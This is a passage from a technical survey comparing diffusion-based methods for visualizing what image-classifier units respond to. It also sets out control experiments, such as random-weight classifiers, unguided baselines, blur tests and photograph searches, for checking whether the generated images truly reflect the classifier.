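so the average score is half of what it should be. Setting $\beta$ to about 1.33 in the code restores the variance of 5 and gives exactly the right distribution. Such a repair depends on the simple shape of this score. When the score has several peaks, as with the two dogs facing left and right, the guidance can push towards the wrong one, and no choice of $\beta$ corrects that in general.

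The optimized image at the lone peak $5w$ is atypical, but it also has the advantage of showing only $w$. In a tilted sample, $w$ makes up only 0.25% of the squared length, so a viewer would hardly see it. About 400 samples would have to be averaged before $w$ was as strong as the remaining noise. Photographs are less extreme because an object that activates a unit usually fills much of the frame, but a faint texture that activates a unit can also be hard to see in a sample.

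The example leaves out adversarial patterns. Under this prior every direction is equally natural, so the denoiser has nothing to filter.

### The methods side by side

| | Guidance on the predicted clean image | Universal guidance | Latent optimization | Pixel optimization with the denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per image | Low | Medium to high, depending on $k$ and $m$ | High | Medium |
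| Memory | Both networks | Both networks | The larger of the two, with checkpointing | Classifier only |
| Sensitive to | Strength, which varies with the unit | Strength, repeats and backward steps, which affect one another | Starting noise, learning rate, stopping point | Balance of the two gradients, order of noise levels |
| Variety between runs | High | High | Mostly from different starts | Low |
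| Typical artifact | Repeated textures, or a pattern on an unrelated scene | Fine grain from backward steps | Warped objects, misleading texture from the decoder | Smooth surfaces, strong colours, leftover classifier noise |
| Published use on classifier units | Features and neurons of DINOv3, and modelled neurons of the visual cortex | Class outputs | Neurons and class outputs | Face attributes |

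The last row should have some influence on the choice, because only guided sampling and latent optimization have published results on hidden units. No paper in the table compares all four methods on the same units, so the recommendations below combine the published results with each algorithm's cost and behaviour.

### Which method for which case

**For thousands of units**, guided sampling is the only practical choice among the four. At 96 seconds per image, four images for each of 1,000 units take about 107 hours on one H100. A 100-step schedule should cut that to roughly 11 hours, provided the activations still reach their targets. Scanning a photograph collection first makes sense because a single scan covers every unit in little more than an hour and supplies the target activations. A fixed gradient length and a cap on the score avoid a separate search for each unit. Units that stay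 far below their target can be sampled again with two or four repeats in the middle steps.

**One unit in depth.** Compute matters less when studying a single unit, and the main risk is mistaking one kind of image for everything the unit responds to. Guided samples from a dozen starting noises at each of three or four activation levels give an overview, and take about as many denoiser passes as three or four latent optimizations. Latent optimization can then refine a few of the best samples, and is most useful when the details have to be right. In Wallace and colleagues' test of generating a particular dog in a new setting, DOODL succeeded many times as often as one-step guidance when the image had to show the same dog, but only about twice as often (52% against 25%) when a similar dog was enough.

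**Changes to a given photograph.** Latent optimization suits this task because inversion gives it a starting point that already reproduces the photograph. DiG-IN used it to raise and lower the activations of single neurons. One-step guidance has a harder trade-off between preserving the photograph and changing it. In Wallace and colleagues' editing test, its results had little to do with the original photograph when sampling started from full noise, so they started it halfway, which preserves the layout but limits how much can change. DOODL produced satisfactory edits significantly more often in that test, although the goal was to make the picture more attractive, not to change a unit's activation. For class outputs, cone projection is an alternative if a robust classifier for the same classes is available.

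For a unit that responds to low-level features such as stripes, edges or a colour, a photographic prior can hide the pattern in a scene, so ordinary pixel optimization such as MACO is a sensible first try. It takes half the time and memory of EnergyDPS. If the result is mostly high-frequency noise, adding the denoiser as a regularizer can help, with the last updates at low noise levels to keep fine texture. EnergyDPS got better image-quality ratings than MACO in layer 5, but an image can look like a photograph without showing a texture clearly.

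When memory is limited, the safest first option is to split the backward pass as described above, which lowers the peak memory of guided sampling without changing its gradient. The next is to drop the denoiser's derivative, using either the manifold-preserving step or score distillation. Both also save time, but the denoiser no longer filters the classifier's gradient, and the manifold-preserving step, run without its autoencoder, did worst on ImageNet classes in Ye and colleagues' benchmark. A pixel-space diffusion model at 256 pixels avoids the decoder, whose full-resolution activations can take up much of the memory in a latent model. Scoring crops one at a time and adding up their gradients gives the same update as scoring them together, but stores far less at once.

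## Testing whether the image shows the classifier or something else

Even when an image is realistic and has a high activation, its content can come from the diffusion model, a text prompt or a helper network rather than the classifier. The tests below help identify the source. The first five each change one part of the run, and the last two examine the finished image.

| Test | What it detects | Who needs it most |
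|---|---|---|
| Same seed, guidance off | Content that appears without the classifier | Latent optimization that starts from a prompt |
| Several seeds at matched activation | Accidents of one starting point | Latent and pixel optimization |
| Classifier with random weights | Content that doesn't depend on what the classifier learned | Cone projection |
| Helper or prompt removed | Content from that one source | Cone projection, the patch filter, prompted latent optimization |
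| Different diffusion model | Habits of the diffusion model | Guidance on the predicted clean image |
| Activation after mild blur, resizing or compression | Fine detail that raises the score without visible meaning | Pixel optimization, universal guidance with backward steps |
| Search for real photographs | Explanations that hold only for generated images | Every method, above all for claims about a classifier's errors |

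### Guidance off, then more seeds

A run from the same seed without guidance shows what the diffusion model generates on its own. If the sampler adds noise at each step, both runs must use the same noise. For latent optimization, the baseline is the image before the first update, and for pixel optimization it is a run at $\beta = 0$.

Comparing an edited photograph with the original overstates the classifier's influence, because adding noise and removing it changes the photograph even if the guidance is useless. Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, measured the perceptual distance between photographs and their edited versions. Without a helper network, the average distance was 0.25 when an accurate classifier guided the edit and 0.22 when an untrained network did. Most of the measured change therefore did not depend on what the classifier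 had learned.

Augustin and colleagues generated ordinary Stable Diffusion images. Two vision transformers, one adversarially robust and one standard, classified most of them correctly. Raising the robust network's confidence while lowering the standard one's kept the objects' shapes but made their surfaces smooth and cartoon-like. Reversing the objective from the same starting images gave richer textures and changed the shapes. Because both sets of changes started from the same images, Stable Diffusion's own tendencies cannot explain why they were opposite.

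More seeds are necessary because four images can share an element by chance. Suppose there are 100 common elements, such as foliage or a blue sky, and each appears independently in 30% of unguided images. The chance that at least one of them appears in every image is about 56% with four images and below 1% with eight. It helps to generate at least eight images and count how often the supposed theme occurs in an unguided batch.

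Agreement between seeds is weak evidence that an image reflects the classifier if the runs start from nearly the same point. *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) searched the input space of a face generator for images that activate a unit, and repeated runs produced similar faces. The only randomness was a noise input to the generator, so the paper warns that the runs give a limited view of the possible results. Latent optimization has the same limitation when every run starts from the same prompt.

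### A classifier with random weights

Replacing the classifier's trained weights with random ones removes everything it learned. If the images still show the content attributed to the classifier, that content must come from somewhere else.

Väth and colleagues included this control, an AlexNet with random weights, in a large evaluation of class counterfactuals made with diffusion models. They used 50 ImageNet photographs from each of six classes, eleven target classes and seven classifiers, including the random AlexNet. They ran every combination with and without cone projection, which uses gradients from an adversarially robust helper classifier, and with and without the predicted clean image as the classifier's input, producing 92,400 images.

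The main results cover one closely related target for each source class, such as "leopard" for a cheetah. The next table gives the percentage of images that classifiers placed in the target class. The last two columns give the range over the other trained classifiers, excluding the robust helper because it helped make the images. The values without projection come from the published differences.

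| Guiding classifier | By itself, with projection | By itself, without | By others, with projection | By others, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random AlexNet | 0 | 0 | 14–23 | 0–4 |
| Trained AlexNet | 99 | 98 | 38–43 | 6–10 |
| ConvNeXt | 95 | 83 | 36–54 | 5–20 |
| Swin | 90 | 71 | 41–64 | 6–28 |
| SimCLR | 45 | 57 | 7–17 | 1–3 |

With projection, an untrained network produced images that other classifiers assigned to the target class up to 23% of the time. Without projection, they assigned almost none to it. The helper must have supplied the leopard spots. A random gradient should be nearly perpendicular to the helper's, so the helper evidently supplied them while contributing only about a quarter of each update's squared length.

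These rates are between a quarter and two-thirds of those for the trained AlexNet, ConvNeXt and Swin when the same classifier scores both sets of images. SimCLR, which learned its features without labels, did worse than the random network whichever classifier scored the images. The SimCLR images made with projection are therefore not evidence of what it has learned about the target classes.

The effect depends strongly on the pair of classes. The random network's rates had a standard deviation of 11 to 13 percentage points across the six source classes, and they fell to 5–7% when the target was unrelated to the photograph. So the helper's influence was largest for similar classes, which are also the natural choice for counterfactuals.

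Väth and colleagues propose discarding every image that the explained classifier doesn't assign to the target class. This would have removed all of the random network's images, but only 5% of ConvNeXt's and 10% of Swin's. The rule doesn't replace the control, because an image that passes can still get its visible content from the helper.

*A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) generated convincing textures without a helper by matching the activations of an untrained network. It argues that a visualization which works equally well without training reflects the network's architecture rather than what it learned. This warning applies less directly to activation maximization, because the method matched a given texture, which already supplied much of the content.

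For a hidden unit, the trained network and the random control need comparable target activations, because activations in a random network have a different scale. One option is to set each target the same number of standard deviations above that unit's average on ordinary photographs. Otherwise the random network's gradient may be too small to guide the diffusion model, and the trained network could pass the test only because the control had almost no guidance.

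A milder version changes only some of the weights. *Visualizing Transfer Learning* reversed the signs of a neuron's largest weights, a few more each time, and generated a new face after each change. Most of the changes hardly affected the face, but a few altered it considerably. If the image stays much the same after heavy damage to the unit, the generator is probably responsible for much of the image. However, a single unaffected image may only mean that the damaged weights were unimportant.

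### Removing the helper or the prompt

As the table above shows, the trained Swin classifier still accepted 71% of its own images when the helper, projection, was removed, but the share that other classifiers accepted fell to between 6% and 28%. Väth and colleagues conclude that most of these images are adversarial. A low share can also mean that Swin uses features the other networks don't use. The same ambiguity affects transfer between models of visual neurons.

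Removing a helper is especially important when people may act on the picture. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2023) used cone projection to add or remove signs of eye disease in retinal images. In a user study, experts could not distinguish the results from real images. But a picture can look real even if the ordinary classifier doesn't rely on the lesions in it. A third run guided by the robust helper alone would help check whether it does. If that run produces the same lesions, the picture gives little information about the ordinary classifier.

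A prompt can take over in the same way. In the great white shark experiment described earlier, the text changed what the images showed while the feature's activation hardly moved. Zhou and colleagues had added a second term to the tilted distribution:

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,\exp\big(\beta\,s(x) + \eta\,f(x)\big).$$

Here $s$ is the feature's activation, $f$ is the CLIP text score, and $\eta$ sets the text's influence. They show four images:

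| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature activation | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.7 | 16.1 |
| CLIP text score | 4.2 | 10.1 | 31.3 | 40.8 |

A reader who saw only the last image and its activation of 16.1 could easily conclude that the feature detects sharks.

Replacing the text with a reference picture had the same effect. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded pixel similarity to that picture, the images increasingly reproduced it while the activation stayed about the same. These demonstrations show that matching the activation doesn't prevent a prompt from dominating the image, but they cover only a few images, so they don't show how often this happens in practice.

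Latent optimization often needs a prompt, but its wording can stay fixed. Augustin and colleagues kept it fixed for photographs that EVA02 had misclassified. The description already named the correct class, so they couldn't start the optimization closer to that class by replacing the class name. The optimization still produced meaningful changes that gave the correct class a high probability. But it also adjusted the encoded prompt, so a stricter test would optimize only the starting noise.

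### A different diffusion model

A second diffusion model, trained on different images, has different biases. Features that appear in both models' images at the same unit activation are therefore more likely to come from the unit.

Zhou and colleagues say that an explanation should be understood relative to the chosen prior. In the test described earlier, they replaced an ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on faces and found lower image quality. They did not report the activations or whether people saw the same concept in both sets of images, which matter more than image quality. For example, if a feature seems to respond to mesh on ImageNet images, it would be useful to know whether the face model also produces mesh, such as a veil or a hairnet.

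The second prior can also be much simpler. *Visualizing Transfer Learning* compared faces from its generator with images made using hand-designed penalties, and found that the two kinds of image supported and refined each other. A diffusion-based visualization can be compared in the same way with a MACO image, which takes little compute to make. Zhou and colleagues observed that for many features, prompt-optimized images differed in content from the top photographs, the MACO images and the guided samples, which agreed better with one another, so the prompt is the likely source of the difference.

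A worse image with the second prior doesn't necessarily count against the explanation. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) used a generator trained to reconstruct images from CaffeNet's features. The generator gave its best visualizations for CaffeNet and worse ones for GoogLeNet and ResNet, although those networks classify more accurately. A poor match between generator and classifier can therefore make an image worse even when the unit's concept is clear.

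### Measuring the activation again

An adversarial pattern often depends on exact pixel values. Blurring the image slightly, shrinking it and enlarging it again, or saving it as a JPEG can destroy the pattern while leaving the visible content almost unchanged. If the activation drops a lot after one of these changes, it may have depended on an adversarial pattern rather than on the visible content.

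Some units respond to fine texture, so real photographs that activate the unit should go through the same changes. If the unit keeps 90% of its activation on the photographs but 40% on the generated image, its response to the generated image probably relies on detail that the photographs don't have.

The test is less informative if the optimization already included the same kind of change. For example, DiG-IN adds noise to its random crops, so its images should tolerate noise of that strength whether or not they are meaningful. Augustin and colleagues point out that diffusion models can remove adversarial perturbations. This suggests a stronger test, in which one adds a little noise to the finished image, removes it by unguided sampling and measures the activation again.

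Activations in earlier layers can reveal differences that the unit's own activation does not. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) compared how Inception-V1, an older ImageNet classifier, processes visualizations and photographs of the same class. Their activations differed in the earlier layers and became more similar only in the last third of the network. A visualization can therefore produce a high final activation through different intermediate activations than photographs do.

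*Feature Accentuation* (2024) made the same comparison for a method that starts from a photograph and penalizes changes in an early layer's activations. The measure was the correlation between two images' hidden activations. The method's images correlated more strongly with photographs of the class than those photographs did with one another, which the paper presents as a sign that the network processes the method's images naturally.

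A simple model shows why the higher correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose each photograph's activations are the sum of a part common to the class and an independent individual part, and the common part makes up a fraction $r$ of the variance. Two photographs then have a correlation of $r$, but an image containing only the common part has a correlation of $\sqrt{r}$ with each of them. If $r = 0.25$, the photographs have a correlation of 0.25 with each other and 0.5 with the image. An exaggerated image of the class can therefore correlate more strongly with photographs than they do with each other, without being more natural. A clearly lower correlation is more useful, because it indicates that the image takes a different route through the classifier than photographs do. Neither paper tested diffusion-based images, but the same calculation could be done for them with only the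 classifier and a set of photographs.

### Finding real photographs

The strongest check is to predict which photographs will activate the unit and then look for them. Augustin and colleagues did this for the errors of a zero-shot CLIP classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose name best matches it. For a given class, they generated images that received a high probability from this classifier and a low one from a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet. Then they searched LAION-5B, a very large collection of web images, for photographs with the same content.

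| Class chosen by CLIP | What the images showed | Result of the photograph search |
|---|---|---|
| Waffle iron | Waffles without an iron | Confirmed, but some waffles misled the ConvNeXt too |
| Steel arch bridge | Stone arch bridges | Many matching photographs |
| Wooden spoon | Spoons on a wooden table | Many matching photographs |
| Space bar | A bar and outer space | Only a few matching photographs |

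In each case, CLIP seems to have responded to parts of the class name. Replacing the ConvNeXt with a vision transformer produced similar images, so the errors did not depend on the second classifier.

The search shows that such photographs exist, but not how common the errors are. The search tool uses CLIP to match photographs to text, so it may return too many photographs that the tested classifier also matches to those words. A labelled dataset gives a better estimate. The same CLIP classifier labelled seven of the 50 viaduct images in ImageNet's validation set (14%) as steel arch bridges.

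For a hidden unit, a fair search starts from a written description of the generated images and collects photographs without looking at their activations. The collection should include near misses, such as calm water and foam on beer if the description is "foam on water". The results support the description if photographs that fit it activate the unit clearly more than the near misses do.

A separate test is to search the diffusion model's training data to see whether the generator copied a picture. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues looked for the training image of the same class closest to each generated one, comparing both pixels and internal features, and found no evidence of copying.

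### What natural images cannot reveal

An explanation can pass all of these tests and still miss the pattern that activates the unit most. Suppose a unit's activation is 16 for tennis balls and 40 for a fine checkerboard that no photograph contains. Guided samples will show tennis balls with any seed and any photographic prior. The activation will persist after blurring, and photographs of real tennis balls will also activate the unit. The checkerboard never appears because the diffusion model gives it practically no probability.

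Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior can miss unnatural evidence that influences the model. For example, Augustin and colleagues compared DiG-IN with an earlier attack that optimized pixels directly. The attack activated the neurons more strongly, but its images showed mostly artificial patterns. Such patterns may be irrelevant to how a classifier behaves on ordinary photographs, but they are essential for finding out how someone could manipulate it.

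Optimizing the pixels once without a photographic prior gives a rough idea of what the diffusion model's images leave out. If the result activates the unit much more than any natural-looking image does, and the activation stays high after mild blurring, the unit also responds to something the diffusion model doesn't produce. That image belongs next to the realistic ones, labeled with its activation, even if nobody can name what it shows.
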